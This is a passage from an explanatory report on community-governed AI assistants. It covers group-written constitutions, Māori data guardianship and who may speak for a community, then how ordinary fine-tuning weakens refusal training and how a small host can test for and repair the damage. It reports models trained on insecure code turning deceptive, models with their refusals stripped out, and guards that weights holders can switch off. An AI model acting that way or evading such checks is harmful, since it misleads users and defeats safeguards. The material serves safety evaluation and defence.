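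The public model's answers to opinion surveys matched Americans' views slightly less well than the other model's, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think the public model declined more often to give an opinion. If so, it may still be the model that the representative sample wanted, even though its answers were less representative, because people can reasonably ask for an impartial assistant without wanting one that shares their politics.

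Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The housing cooperative's members might vote for both honesty about risks and reassurance for people in distress, and these principles would conflict almost every time a tenant in arrears asked about eviction. Separate votes on each principle would not establish which should take priority.

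### Four ways to make a model comply

A group can apply its constitution in several ways. The simplest is to paste it into the system prompt. Community Models uses a more elaborate process, in which the model compares the question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees it. The other two options change the model's weights. One is fine-tuning on examples, which trains the model to imitate answers that members approve of. The other is preference training, which Huang and colleagues used with a model judging the answers. A model also judged the answers for Apertus.

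| Method | Cost to a small host | How it can fail | What members can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An hour's editing, and slightly more computing for every question | The model overlooks or misreads a principle, or a user talks it out of one | The whole prompt, if the host publishes it |
| Four-step check | Up to four runs of the model for each answer | The same model writes and judges the draft, so it may misread a principle twice | The constitution, and the drafts and judgements if the host keeps them |
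| Fine-tuning on examples | Many good examples, a rented GPU and time for testing | The model picks up habits that nobody intended, and may lose some of its safety training | The examples, but not what the weights have learned from them |
| Preference training | Many pairs of answers, a reliable judge and someone who can run the training | The judge's reading of a principle replaces the members' reading | The principles and rankings, but not what the weights have learned |

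For most small hosts the choice is probably between the system prompt and the four-step check. The check can leave a record of why an answer changed, but the tenant waits longer and the cooperative pays for more computing. It also tests answers against values, while many bad answers are factual errors. If the assistant drafts the false claim that the cooperative never acts on arrears of less than six months, the model will not catch the error by applying a principle about honesty unless it also has the relevant page of the rulebook.

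The setup instructions for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)*, the published code for Community Models, list settings for only one AI service, Anthropic's. The communities' chatbots therefore probably ran on a model that Anthropic could change or withdraw. A volunteer could connect an open-weight model instead, although one with 8 billion parameters would presumably be worse at evaluating its own drafts.

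Fine-tuning on examples has a different weakness, which is that examples don't include the reasons behind them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two models ask what this means. An annotator preferred the longer reply because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the annotator's choice might conclude that people like detail. If a brusque administrator wrote most of the past replies in the cooperative's training data, its model may have learned to be brusque as well as learning the rules on rent.

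Bell and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons along with their preferences. They also found that people who compare actual answers mostly comment on directness and helpfulness, while people asked in general terms what AI should do are more likely to raise safety and fairness. People seldom have reason to mention safety when the answers they see are safe. With little effort, the cooperative could ask for a reason with every thumbs-down and separately ask members what the assistant must never do.

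### How well models recognise what a community values

Both the four-step check and preference training rely on a judge that can tell what the community would approve of. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017 in 15 Reddit communities, ranging from r/AskHistorians to r/socialism. Half the comments were among the top 5% in their community by votes, and the other half came from the bottom 70%. Models had to sort the comments into these two groups.

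A model's score was the probability that it ranked a random popular comment above a random less popular one, so guessing scores 0.5. Large commercial models scored at most 0.62 with prompting, even when the prompt included the preceding comment and a description of the community. Models with only 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on the community's comments, scored between 0.64 and 0.71. A small text classifier did best, at 0.74. With simple prompts, the large models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued, often because they overlooked inside jokes, casual humour and personal experience.

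That 80% probably exaggerates the problem. Goyal and colleagues asked the prompted models whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were. A model that took the question literally would answer no most of the time. The prompted models also gave only yes-or-no answers, which put them at a disadvantage on this measure against a classifier that gives probabilities. The large models in the test, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are also well behind the current ones.

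In Goyal and colleagues' study, the best classifier scored 0.74 when they trained a separate copy for each Reddit community, and 0.73 when they trained one copy on all 15 together. Most of what it learned therefore seems to be common across Reddit, which only weakly supports their conclusion that recognising local preferences takes training on the particular community. Even the best score is far from reliable, and each community supplied up to 4,000 labelled comments for training. A housing cooperative with 300 members has nothing like that many. It should treat a model's prediction that an answer fits the members' values as a guess, and have some members read a sample of answers.

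### Three constitutions and little use

The Collective Intelligence Project tried Community Models with a range of groups and reports on three of them. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted an assistant fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain policy with local examples. A network of Nigerian social media influencers wanted one that would warn them about misinformation and privacy, respect the country's different cultures and religions, and suggest local solutions before foreign ones.

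The third group, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning from long prison sentences. They wanted somewhere to ask questions they could not safely ask elsewhere, because a therapist who works for a parole department may pass on what they say to a parole agent. In their constitution, they told the model to always send people to a lawyer before a parole officer. This rule is the best evidence in the trials for consulting a community, because the standard advice to "talk to your parole officer" sounds harmless to most people, and a panel of outside experts might well have approved it.

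All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but mostly went no further. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that participants often didn't use the models much, though it gives no usage figures. One explanation it offers is that most people use AI alone, and anyone can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want from it. Another is that groups easily agreed on "be respectful" but found it much harder to say what a respectful answer would look like, or where existing chatbots went wrong. The project now suggests starting with specific failures.

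It also suggests using the method where one system serves many people who cannot change it, such as a school district's AI tutor. The housing assistant fits this description fairly well. A tenant can ask ChatGPT about housing law, but only the cooperative's assistant has the cooperative's rulebook, and she cannot edit its prompt. She also has more interest in the rules than an influencer has in a general chatbot, which is a reason to expect more use. However, nobody has yet reported a trial in such a setting.

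The name "community model" gives little indication of how a chatbot got its principles. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists the three groups' chatbots alongside one based on quotations from the film director Werner Herzog and another based on quotations from David Lynch, so a member who wants to know whether anyone voted on a chatbot's principles has to ask to see the poll.

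### Control through consent and guardianship

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, began with control over its data. It has archived broadcasts since 1990 and used them to build a model that turns spoken Māori into text. Transcription is a narrower task than answering questions, but it makes the values easier to see. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), the station's staff describe themselves as responsible to the five tribes of the Far North.

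The archive was too small to train the model. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post from the company whose software Te Hiku uses, the station first sought the support of elders and recorded their voices. It then asked the public to read phrases aloud. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) reports that this produced 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days. The station bought its own GPUs at half price and trained the model locally. Unlike almost everyone whose writing was used to train a large language model, the people who gave their voices knew who would hold the recordings and what they were for.

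Leoni and colleagues also describe a new version of the model that made fewer errors overall and handled changes of speaker better, but was worse at transcribing a regional pronunciation. People in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

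The station's language specialists would not allow its use. Another new fault, confusing two words that begin sentences, did not stop the release because the results were still grammatical. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had weakened the link between the "h" sound and the "wh" spelling. They added about 90 hours of speech with more regional variation and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that mixed the two languages, and the fault went away.

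This is a more convincing case of community control than any of the three constitutions. The station turned a value, respect for how local people speak, into a test that a model could pass or fail, and gave two or three people who knew the language the power to stop a release. The housing cooperative could do the same without training a model, by writing 30 questions that tenants really ask, having the administrator mark the answers, and refusing to install any new version that gets the eviction questions wrong.

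Te Hiku controls what others do with its work through the Kaitiakitanga License. A *kaitiaki* is a guardian. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig describes information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own. The version for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's set of language tools, covers the data and any models made from it, and allows access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from public tools, so opening everything would mainly benefit others.

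The drawback of this licence is that a stranger has to ask Te Hiku, which decides whether to allow the use, whereas under an Apache licence they could tell in advance. The licence also works only if it stays attached to the material, and conditions often disappear as people pass models on. A New Zealand government lab addresses this for its Māori cultural content by putting the licence wording inside the image, report or video itself, according to Digital.govt.nz's *sharing cultural content made with the lab*.

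Another Māori project still relies on outsiders. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic voice that its developer, Keegan, has chosen not to release publicly. Keegan is discussing guardianship with the three tribes of the speaker, Katipa, and thinks they should be the guardians, not the university. A company donated one year of hosting and computing power. If the tribes become guardians, they could then have to find someone to pay for running the model.

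Creative writers have come to similar ideas. *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap* (Guo, Schnitzler and Gero, 2026) reports on four online workshops, held in the first half of 2025, at which over one hundred writers imagined how they would run a language model of their own. The writers came up with 259 comparisons, including a compost heap, a church and the graffiti in a bar's toilets, and worked through some of them in small groups.

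The writers insisted on consent, and many wanted it to expire. Contributors might have to renew it, and one group wanted a kill switch in case the community became inactive. They disliked formal gatekeeping but worried about who would contribute, and were drawn to places like churches, where anyone can come in but taking on a formal role is harder. Most cared less about payment than about some recognisable trace of their writing in the results. They also preferred small models that could run on their own computers.

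Expiring consent is hard to apply to a large model, as the Apertus team's problems with deletion show, but much easier to apply to a LoRA file. A writers' group could delete the file every year and train a new one on the work of writers who had renewed their consent, although this would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. The original model is the bigger obstacle. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that taking consent seriously probably means giving up many current models, because their developers never asked authors for consent.

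The workshops are evidence of what some writers want, but only weak evidence of what would work. Participants volunteered, the organisers steered them towards community governance, and no participant had to run anything. Writers who reject AI altogether probably stayed away.

### Who may speak for a community

People who argue that a vote confers authority usually appeal to fairness. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about values may still accept principles chosen through a fair process. In their experiment, every participant had an equal chance to propose and vote. Fairness is a good reason to prefer a vote to a volunteer's private opinion, but it applies only to people who could take part.

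The organisers decide who takes part, often for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. They did not expect this to bias the sample much, and noted that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That leaves a large minority who may not have qualified but will still encounter chatbots at their bank or clinic. Polis then excludes people who cast few votes, and moderators remove statements. The housing cooperative would have to decide whether tenants' partners or people on the waiting list can vote. Thirty voters would speak for all 300 members only if the cooperative's rules already allow a meeting of that size to make decisions.

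I think this points to where the authority comes from.

A poll gets its authority from the group's existing rules. Te Hiku answers to tribes that existed long before its model, and Keegan went to three tribes without first polling Māori speakers in general. The cooperative has a members' meeting and an elected board, so if the board adopts a constitution after a Polis vote, members know whom to blame and how to remove them. Members would not know this if a volunteer ran the same poll and pasted the results into the prompt.

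Group-aware consensus partly protects dissenters. It stops a majority from imposing a principle that a minority group rejects, but it does not help a minority get a principle that it needs. Suppose 38 of the 40 people in the smaller group want the assistant to stop keeping logs of conversations about debt, but only 40 of the other 100 agree. The score is 0.37 and the proposal fails. Whatever the host had already set up stays in place, and if the host has set nothing, the developer's training determines what the assistant does, so the assistant is not neutral on the matter in either case.

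Polis groups people by their votes, so some minorities never appear as a group. A dozen wheelchair users whose other opinions differ could be spread across several groups, and their shared objection would barely affect the score.

Communities also disagree about how much an individual can claim against the group. The Māori data governance principles on Taiuru's blog call for balancing individual and collective rights, with collective rights prevailing in some contexts. A housing cooperative could not easily take that view of a tenant's privacy. At a minimum, it owes people who lost the vote a list of the rejected proposals with their scores, a date for reopening the question, and a way to get an answer from a person. Access to a person matters most where leaving is hard. A Sri Lankan journalist who dislikes the group's chatbot can use another one, but a tenant would have to move house.

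People outside the group have no vote but may still bear the consequences. The Nigerian influencers reach millions of followers, and being a follower gave no one a say in the constitution. A tenant may ask the assistant about a neighbour by name. Bell and colleagues draw on the political philosopher John Rawls for the idea that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone over whom it has authority. Taken literally, this would give every follower and neighbour a veto, so no small group could meet the standard.

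A more workable rule would separate the group's own affairs from other people's interests. Members can decide how formal the assistant sounds, which language it answers in and when it refers someone to the administrator, but their vote cannot override the neighbour's interest in not having the assistant repeat false claims about her. She can reasonably demand a named contact, a correction and an end to the false answers, whether or not she has paid rent to the cooperative.

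## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and what a small host can restore

Fine-tuning a model to suit the members can also undo some of the developer's safety training. The housing cooperative's volunteer used a rulebook and old replies to tenants, which contain nothing dangerous, but the finished assistant may still help with requests that the original model refused.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained a leading model on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and it then complied with harmful requests more often. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) credit them with discovering this effect in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. Researchers have since repeated the result on many open-weight models, including with LoRA. According to research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*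 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously weaken a model's safety training.

### Why harmless examples have this effect

Fine-tuning on examples makes the example answers more probable. For each one, the software tries to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −[log p(first word) + log p(second word) + … + log p(last word)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to each word of the example answer, given the question and the words so far. With LoRA, where W' = W + s·B·A, the software adjusts every number in B and A slightly after each batch of examples, in the direction that lowers L.

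L does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. If every example shows a question followed by a helpful reply, the model may lower L most easily by becoming more willing to answer questions of any kind. W still contains the developer's safety training, but the model now computes with W'.

One explanation for why such a small change matters so much is that safety behaviour depends on only a few of the many directions in which the weights can vary, and new training overwrites it. Seth and colleagues describe this account but note that it is contested, because another team found no clean separation between the changes that affect safety and those that affect ability. The dispute matters in practice because several repair tools are designed to find and restore the part of the weights responsible for safety. If there is no separate part, these tools will disturb other behaviour too.

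Wang and colleagues followed the change as it happened. They trained one copy of a model on safe answers and another on harmful ones, which gave them a "safe" and a "dangerous" direction in the space of possible weights. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and measured

drift = (weights now − weights at the start) · v

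where v is one of the two directions, scaled to length 1. Drift in the dangerous direction grew throughout, while drift in the safe direction stayed near zero. At first the model tolerated this. Its safety score slipped only from about 5 to 4 as the drift rose from 0 to 6, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed.

### Which training data do the most damage

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and asked each version 288 harmful questions. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which was their threshold for weakened refusals. The table covers the 105 versions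 they made with LoRA from seven of the models.

| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions and answers | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions and answers | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming requests | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 of 21, all from one model | A few points at most in the other models |
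| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

One test question asked how to rob a bank. Llama-3.1-8B refused, and it still refused after training on mathematics problems. After the same amount of training on Alpaca (1,600 examples), it began to set out a plan.

The cooperative's old replies to tenants are much more like Alpaca and Dolly than like an exam, so the volunteer should expect the worse result. Llama-3.1-8B is the same size as the cooperative's model. LoRA training on the three instruction datasets raised its rate of harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, raised it to between 54% and 84%.

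Stopping training early helps only partly. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 points overall, 9 of them in the first eighth of training. Results also depend on the random seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different seed, the compliance rate typically differed by 5 points and once by 26. A good result from one run is therefore weak evidence about the next, even with identical data.

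### The model still recognises a harmful request

After fine-tuning, a model could refuse less often because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm but answers anyway. Cao and colleagues used probes to distinguish between these explanations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something, here whether a request is harmful, from the numbers inside a model at one point in its calculation. The researchers fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

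At the last word of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. A few steps later, just before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Probes show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. Still, the result is consistent with the weakened versions being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones but being less likely to act on the difference.

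Harmful training data may change a model more deeply than harmless data does. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on just ten harmful examples and found that the internal directions associated with refusing had themselves shifted. This is a reason to be more hopeful about repairing the cooperative's model than a model trained to misbehave.

### Changes that a refusal test would miss

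Fine-tuning can change more than refusals. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect "emergent misalignment". A housing cooperative is unlikely to train a model on data like this, but its past replies might include some that misled tenants about their rights. No one seems to have tested how many such replies a model can be trained on before the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects.

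People often call training data harmless without having read it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports scores for 100,000 exchanges from HealthCareMagic, a widely used collection of patients' questions and replies. A language model graded each exchange for medical safety, and only 28% received one of the two safest grades out of five. Clinicians might grade more leniently, but training on such a collection still teaches a model a good deal of doubtful advice.

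Ordinary fine-tuning can also affect bias and truthfulness. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on programming examples made a model better at Python and more prone to stereotypes. Training on medical questions raised its medical scores, but it did worse on a test of common falsehoods with every standard method of choosing the examples.

Of the published cases, lending is the closest to housing. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. On a general safety test, refusals fell slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On questions designed to draw out discrimination, however, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. The discrimination results would fit a test of 24 questions. If so, refusals fell only from two to none, but discriminatory answers rose from 16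 to 23, which is harder to dismiss. The original model already did badly on these questions, and a general safety test would not have revealed that.

### Why medical models seem both safer and less safe

Medicine has more published tests than any other field in which small organisations might fine-tune a model, but the results conflict. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did almost no harm to a model's safety training. But when Seth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87% to 57.5%, while its medical knowledge hardly changed. The form of the data may explain the difference, because exam questions have short, fixed answers, while doctors in the conversations give helpful replies to strangers.

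Published medical models vary just as much. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares several with the models they came from. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 59.6 points in UltraMedical and fell by 35.8 points in Aloe-Beta, whose makers had included safety examples in the training. The drop is encouraging, but Aloe-Beta was compared with a Llama model that lacked Meta's safety training, so there was more room to improve.

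*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives nearly the opposite ranking. When the models controlled a robot that assists patients, the UltraMedical family was consistently safer than its originals and the Aloe family was less safe. A third comparison, *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), found a medical version of Qwen3-8B worse than the original on every safety measure. A charity choosing a medical model would reach a different conclusion from each comparison, and should probably give most weight to the test most like its own use.

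### An audit of models that strangers have fine-tuned

In most of these experiments, the researchers themselves did the fine-tuning that weakened the safety training. A volunteer may instead download a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) reports an audit of such models.

Han and Takahashi began with four popular models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and collected 2,688 derivatives from Hugging Face. A keyword search of the model cards left 1,298. They then used a language model to check whether each card documented the task, the training method, the data and anything about safety. It found that 1,067 cards described the task, 362 the training data and 147 safety. Those 147 are 11% of the cards checked, but perhaps nearer 5% of all the derivatives, because the keyword search included words about safety and so probably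 kept most of the cards that mentioned it. Even this may be too high, because their list counts a note that the model's refusals are gone as a safety note.

For the main test they chose eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, and compared each with the official instruction-following model. They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, and reported results on the roughly 40% of prompts that they had kept back when developing their repair method. The results make up four scores from 0 to 100, and higher is always better:

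- safety, the share of harmful requests that the model did not help with
- cyber, the same for requests to help with computer attacks
- excessive refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model did answer
- general ability, the share of knowledge and reasoning questions it got right

| Derivative of Llama-3.2-1B | Purpose | Change in safety | Change in harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
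| Llama-3.2-1B | None: Meta's model before it learned to follow instructions | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling other programs | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing computer threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling other programs | −1.1 | −0.9 |
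| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions step by step | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Average | | −4.9 | +2.6 |

The average fall of 4.9 points includes the first row, which is not a fine-tuned model. Without that row, the average fall is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. Another model in the panel was designed never to refuse. Han and Takahashi chose the models for variety, so neither average estimates the fall for a typical downloaded model.

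The results for individual models are more useful to a host. The model that lost 14 points was trained on a dataset about content safety and its card discusses safety, while the model that gained 6 points has no safety note. Han and Takahashi conclude that such notes are a poor guide. On this evidence, a volunteer who picks a model by its card is doing little better than guessing.

In the Qwen panel, safety rose by 0.7 points on average, but a programming model lost 13.5 points and a program-calling model gained 18.5. The program-calling model's answer rate on harmless requests also fell by 30 points, so much of its apparent safety may be a general reluctance to answer. All four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than the official model, by 20 points on average. In a smaller test, four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points in safety on average.

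These changes look mild compared with those that Cao and colleagues measured, but the audit may understate the damage. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests, and a host's own prompt might not do so. The scoring was also noisy. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. Random errors of this kind tend to shrink real differences. Oddly, the model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points, so either the removal hardly worked or the test could not detect much of its effect.

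### Putting refusals back

The easiest repair is to delete the LoRA file, which restores the original model unless the volunteer has merged the two. The model would lose whatever the training had taught it, but the cooperative could still supply the rulebook through document search, as Hypha does with its staff handbook. This may well be the better design for a host that mainly needs correct facts about rent.

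If the cooperative does want to fine-tune, it can mix refusals into the training data. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) tested this on Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model. After the model was trained on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, a guard model flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, with no detectable rise in English. Leaving out the Korean examples made no difference. A host that tests only in English, or only in the languages it trained on, could therefore miss the damage.

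To fix this, they collected 47 refusals from the original model and added five copies of each to the training data. This reduced the Korean problem more than SafeGrad, a more complicated method that adjusts each training step to conflict less with the model's refusals. SafeGrad left about a third of the rise in place. The extra refusals take little effort to collect, since the volunteer only has to put harmful requests to the original model and save the replies. But the fine-tuned model also refused more harmless requests.

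Other methods repair the weights after training. Han and Takahashi run harmful and harmless prompts through the official model and subtract the average internal state for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction v associated with refusing. They then change each chosen table of weights in the fine-tuned model:

W' = W + λ·v·(vᵀW)

This strengthens the table's existing contribution in direction v. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the small models, that contribution grows by 20% and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The patch is a small file in the same format as a LoRA, so hosts can apply the same file to every derivative of a model and remove it later.

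SafeTune, the software library by Seth and colleagues, collects many such methods. One of them, SafeMERGE, compares the fine-tuned model with a safety-trained reference and blends the two in the layers where they have diverged. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPECTRA, which adds the original model's refusal direction mainly where the weights respond to harmful text.

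| Repair | Reported gain | Effect on harmless requests | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi's patch, Llama-3.2-1B panel | Safety up 8.5 points on average | 2.1 points fewer answered | One or two minutes on one older data-centre GPU, once per model family |
| Han and Takahashi's patch, Llama-3.1-8B panel | Safety up 1.3 points | 4.4 points fewer answered | Not stated |
| SafeMERGE, in Seth and colleagues' medical case | HarmBench refusals up from 57.5% to 72% | 15 points more refused, on average, in Chhabra and colleagues' tests of other models | 4.3 seconds |
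| SPECTRA, on a medical Llama 2 | Successful harmful medical requests down from 29% to 12% | 0.2 points more refused, on average across five models | No training, but settings to tune for each model |

SPECTRA looks best here, but its inventors ran the comparison, and they used models from 2023 and 2024. On average, Han and Takahashi's patch restored more safety than the small Llama models had lost, but it had little effect at 8 billion parameters, the size the cooperative uses. The patch also lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama derivatives, including the one that had become safer without it.

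The seconds and minutes in the table understate the work for a small host, because they cover only the repair itself. A volunteer also has to install the software, find a suitable reference model, try several settings and test each result. A few days seems a reasonable guess for someone new to this. Mistakes can also damage the model. When Seth and colleagues applied one method to their medical model at full strength, its refusal rate fell to 13.5% and its medical score fell from about 51% to 21%. SafeTune's licence is another obstacle. It allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audit but not for commercial exploitation, so a housing cooperative that charges rent would have to find out whether its use counts as commercial.

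### Guard models

A guard model checks the assistant's answers without changing its weights. Public AI relies on Amazon's filter, but a small host can run its own guard model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools. The cooperative could write a policy instructing the guard model to flag any answer that gives out a neighbour's details or ranks applicants by religion.

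At four bits per weight, the 20-billion-parameter version takes up about 10 gigabytes, on top of the assistant's 4. A rented GPU with 24 gigabytes should hold both.

Accuracy is a more serious limit. Nikkumbh and colleagues judged answers to harmful requests themselves and compared several guards' verdicts with their own. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard agreed with them on 26 of 30 answers in English, 22 in Korean and 22 in Chinese, even though they had given it their own rule as its policy. Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard that uses its own categories, agreed with them on 24 in Korean. With only 30 answers per language, these differences mean little, but neither guard was close to perfect.

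Suppose the cooperative's assistant gives 1,000 answers a month, ten of them harmful, and the guard misjudges 4 in 30 harmful and harmless answers alike. It would catch about nine of the harmful answers and wrongly flag about 130 harmless ones. Reviewing the flagged answers at two minutes each would take the administrator more than four hours a month. The number of false flags would probably be lower in practice, since most questions about repairs are easier to judge than the ones in the study. Qwen3Guard flagged only 1.6% of the untuned model's English answers to harmless prompts. Still, the cooperative should run any guard silently for a few weeks and count the flags before letting it block anything.

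A guard can also overestimate how much safety a model has lost through fine-tuning. Three native Korean speakers, who did not know which model had written which answer, confirmed that Tiny Aya had become less safe, but the rise in unsafe answers they found was only 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. The guard also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions, so part of the rise it measured came from a change of style.

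Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can switch such filters off. They add that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. This makes guards nearly useless to a developer worried about what strangers will do with its weights. This weakness matters much less to the cooperative, which wants the guard and controls the server, because its tenants can only type into a web page and so can't switch the guard off.

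### A before-and-after test for the housing cooperative

A small host can't repeat a test with 12,538 prompts and have people read the answers, but a much smaller test would still catch the worst damage. The volunteer puts the same questions to the original model and the fine-tuned one, with the same system prompt and level of quantisation, and with randomness turned off.

| Questions | Number | What counts as a bad answer |
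|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from a public set such as HarmBench | 40 | The model helps |
| Harmful requests about housing, such as how to turn away applicants of one religion or find out a neighbour's debts | 20 | The model helps |
| Harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill mould or get rid of a body of standing water | 20 | The model refuses |
| Questions that tenants really ask, especially about arrears and eviction | 30 | The answer contradicts the rulebook |

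If tenants write in several languages, some of the questions should be in each language. Two people then mark the answers separately, in a shuffled order that hides which model wrote them. A single marker can miss a rise in harm. In the Korean study, one author read the answers first and detected no rise, but all three outside readers detected one.

Putting 110 questions to two models produces 220 answers. If two markers each mark every answer, at a minute per answer, they need a little over seven hours in total. Writing the questions and setting up the test might take another day the first time. The cooperative can then reuse both, though the volunteer must keep the questions out of the training data.

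The 60 harmful requests can detect only large changes. Suppose the fine-tuned model does worse than the original on six of them, a rise of 10 percentage points, and better on none. If fine-tuning made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the wrong way would be 1 in 64, so this result is good evidence of harm. A typical rise after training on Alpaca, 22 points, would be about 13 requests. A rise of 5 points would be only three requests, which could easily be chance.

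Before anyone sees the results, the board should agree on what would stop a release. A sensible rule might be to stop if there are six or more newly harmful answers, or a single new wrong answer about eviction. The host should run the same test again after every repair, since the repair may have made the assistant refuse to discuss mould. It should also do so after every retraining, because results differ between random seeds, and whenever the original weights change. A cooperative that changed its model twice a year would need about two days of marking a year.

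The board can use this test to check whether the volunteer's training made the model noticeably worse. At present, most people who publish a fine-tuned model don't appear to report even that. A pass would not mean the assistant is safe, because the questions are single, direct requests, and a determined user might disguise a request or spread it over several messages. Problems that appear only after launch need other methods.

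### Who knows enough to test, and who can afford to

Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the damage is in their copy, not the one the developer released. In the cooperative, that person is the volunteer, who has the training data, the LoRA file and the original model for comparison. The administrator knows which wrong answers would hurt a tenant. Neither is likely to know what the developer's safety training covered or how to choose λ.

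Developers have that knowledge, along with the staff and computers to run thousands of prompts, but they usually don't know that the cooperative's version exists. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, and that accountability becomes harder to establish as a model passes through many hands. A developer could still help modifiers without seeing their versions by publishing a few hundred refusals to mix into their training data, together with the test questions and the original model's scores, in each language it claims to support. This would take little work, and every modifier could use the same files.

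Hugging Face hosts the derivatives and could in principle test the most popular ones, or at least ask uploaders for scores from before and after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi show that two researchers can audit 20 models this way, but they left thousands untested. A LoRA file that never leaves the cooperative's server would not be on the site, so only three volunteers with other jobs could test it.

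## What volunteer-run social networks show about small hosts

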